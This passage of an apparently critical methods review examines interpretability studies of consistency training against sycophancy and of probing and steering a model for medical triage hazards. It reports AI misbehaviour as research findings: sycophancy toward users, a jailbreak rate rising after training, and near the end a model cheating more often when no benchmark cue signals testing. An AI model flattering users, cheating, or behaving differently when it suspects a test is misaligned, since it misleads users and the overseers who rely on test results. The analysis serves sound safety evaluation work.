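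The study has good controls for part of this claim. For each method, Gautam and colleagues computed the average change that training made to the activations. At layer 13, the changes from the three internal methods had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention outputs and 0.79 in the MLP outputs. Random vectors of the same length had similarities near zero, and the change from fine-tuning without a consistency objective was much less similar. This is reasonable evidence that the three methods change those layers in similar ways and that fine-tuning in general doesn't produce this similarity.

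However, they report these controls only for the directions, not for the patch. Recovery from the patch was highest between layers 22 and 32 of this 34-layer model, well after layer 13. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that patches at the last position delivered the donor's answer word from layer 23 of Gemma-3-4B onward. By that layer, Wu and colleagues' push along the output direction also switched more tool choices than their steering vector did. The patched vector at layer 26 may therefore have corrected the answers simply because it already contained the right letter.

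The end of the recovery curve is again guaranteed. Training changed only attention weights, so both models have the same unembedding, and recovery after the last layer would be 100% on questions the trained model gets right. The test also used only questions the original model got wrong, so it can't measure how often the patch turns right answers into wrong ones. Layer 26 was chosen from a sweep over layers and training methods, so noise may have raised the 78% a little.

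Patches from the model trained on outputs corrected few answers, which Gautam and colleagues count as a difference from the internal methods. But output training had not reduced the effect of the misleading suggestion on this model. The suggestion raised the rate at which the model chose the suggested option by 52.0 percentage points before training, 52.4 after output training, and 0.1 after training on the residual stream. A patch can't supply a correct answer that the model it comes from doesn't give. Qwen3-4B would have been a better model for the comparison, because output training reduced the effect there from 37.8 to 24.2 points.

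Another experiment in the study was certain to succeed. The researchers added one method's average change at an early site and recorded the shift $\delta$ that it caused in the residual stream at a later layer. They then repeated the run and subtracted $\delta$ at the later layer. The steering effect almost disappeared for all four methods, and they concluded that the residual stream transmits it. But if $r$ is the vector without steering, then

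$$(r+\delta)-\delta = r.$$

If the subtraction covers every position that the steering changed, the remaining layers receive exactly what they would have received without steering. The effect must therefore disappear for any vector, including a random one. This result follows from the architecture and is not evidence about consistency training.

Three further patches would show much more about layer 26, at little cost:

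- Take the donor activation from the original model, on the same question without the suggestion. If this corrects as many answers, the patch needn't contain anything that training taught.
- Give the trained model the same question with its options in a different order. If the patch carries resistance to the suggestion, the recipient should choose its own correct letter. If it carries an answer letter, the recipient should choose the donor's.
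- Patch the original model's activation into the trained model, to see whether the trained model depends on that site.

As it stands, the patch shows that changing this site can change the output. It doesn't show that the shared change at layer 13 causes the improvement, or which training method a developer should choose. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a complete causal mechanism.

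Their behavioural results are more useful for deciding whether to use the training. Training on the residual stream nearly eliminated the effect of wrong suggestions in these questions, but on another sycophancy test the model still sided with the user 76% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. Such training can also have serious side effects. When they trained the larger Gemma-3-27B on outputs so that it would stay calm after repeated rejection, the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%.

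### Hazards that a model represents but doesn't report

A safety plan might use interpretability to find an error inside a model and then correct it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 short medical triage cases that physicians had labelled as hazardous or benign. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations at layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in the model's activations and its output.

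That figure is the difference between two unlike quantities. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, while 45% is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold. It would be fairer to set the probe's threshold so that its false-alarm rate matches the model's, about 16%, and then compare the share of hazards each one catches.

The probe's score may also partly reflect where each case came from rather than whether it was hazardous. Half of the cases were written by a physician and half were real patient messages. Hazards made up 66% of the physician-written cases but only 6% of the real messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored at least 0.95 in every layer, including the earliest ones, as one would expect if writing style helped. Scoring the two groups separately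 would show how well the probe detects hazards when it can't use differences between the sources.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors. In Qwen, they clamped features of a sparse autoencoder and steered along the difference between cases the model had flagged and cases it had missed. In Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through labelled concepts, they changed the concepts linked to hazards. For each method, they counted the missed hazards it corrected and the correct detections it lost.

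| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero, Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero, Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1, Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1, Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

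None of these methods would be good enough for triage. The strongest steering left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and changing hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that there are fundamental limits on correcting a model while it runs, but the results have several other possible explanations.

Many of the model's apparent errors were scoring mistakes. A program classified the answers by looking for keywords, and it missed advice phrased in the third person, such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. With an improved program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, or about 105 of the 144 hazards. Roughly 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed may therefore have been answered correctly, in words the original program didn't recognize.

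Basu and colleagues say this doesn't bias the estimated effects, because they used the same program before and after steering. But they also built the steering vector from the program's labels, so the vector may partly encode the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's doctor". Steering could then "correct" a case by changing its phrasing.

The best result, at strength 10, also lacks a random control because the computing time ran out. At strength 5, steering gained 10 cases overall while a random direction lost 6, so the steering direction probably has a specific effect. But the table counts only hazardous cases. A vector that made the model mention emergencies more often would correct missed hazards and lose few detections, while raising false alarms among the 256 benign cases. Without the false-alarm rate after steering, nobody can tell whether the model got better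 at recognising hazards or just issued more warnings.

Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a human. This avoids having to correct the model, but the monitor would have to work at realistic base rates. Suppose it caught 90% of hazards and raised a false alarm on 10% of benign cases. It would produce about 119 true alarms and 7 false ones among the 200 written cases, but 11 true alarms and 19 false ones among the 200 real messages.

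### What a failed intervention can rule out

A tool's failure on realistic cases is a good reason not to use it, but a researcher can learn much less about the mechanism from that failure. Strictly, it shows only that one edit, at one place and strength, had no effect larger than the experiment could detect. For example, correcting none of 79 missed hazards is compatible with a true correction rate of up to 4.6%.

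The autoencoder result needs particular caution because clamping the features didn't change any of the model's outputs, even at double strength or with random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the edit. Compensation could preserve the model's decisions, but it seems unlikely to leave every output unchanged. Code that never applied the edit would give the same result. Raising the strength until the text broke down would show whether the edit reached the model.

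A correctly applied edit can fail to change the answer even when the information matters, because the vector points in the wrong direction or because the rest of the network compensates. Replacing the whole activation with one from a hazard that the model flagged would help distinguish these explanations. If that changes the answer and the vector doesn't, the vector has missed something. If neither changes the answer, the network may be compensating.

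A failed intervention can be most misleading when its result is reassuring. Suppose a developer steers a model against awareness of being tested, and the model behaves just as well as before. The model may behave well even without a test, or the steering vector may not have removed the awareness. The developer could check the vector using the prompt experiment on Fable 5.2, in which the model cheated in 7% of runs with the sentence about a benchmark and 34% without it. A vector that removes awareness of testing should move the rate back towards 34% when the sentence is present. If the rate stays at 7%, the vector may not work, or the sentence may act as a warning against cheating rather than a clue that the model is being tested. In either case, the developer couldn't take the model's unchanged behaviour on other safety tests as evidence that it behaves the same way outside them.
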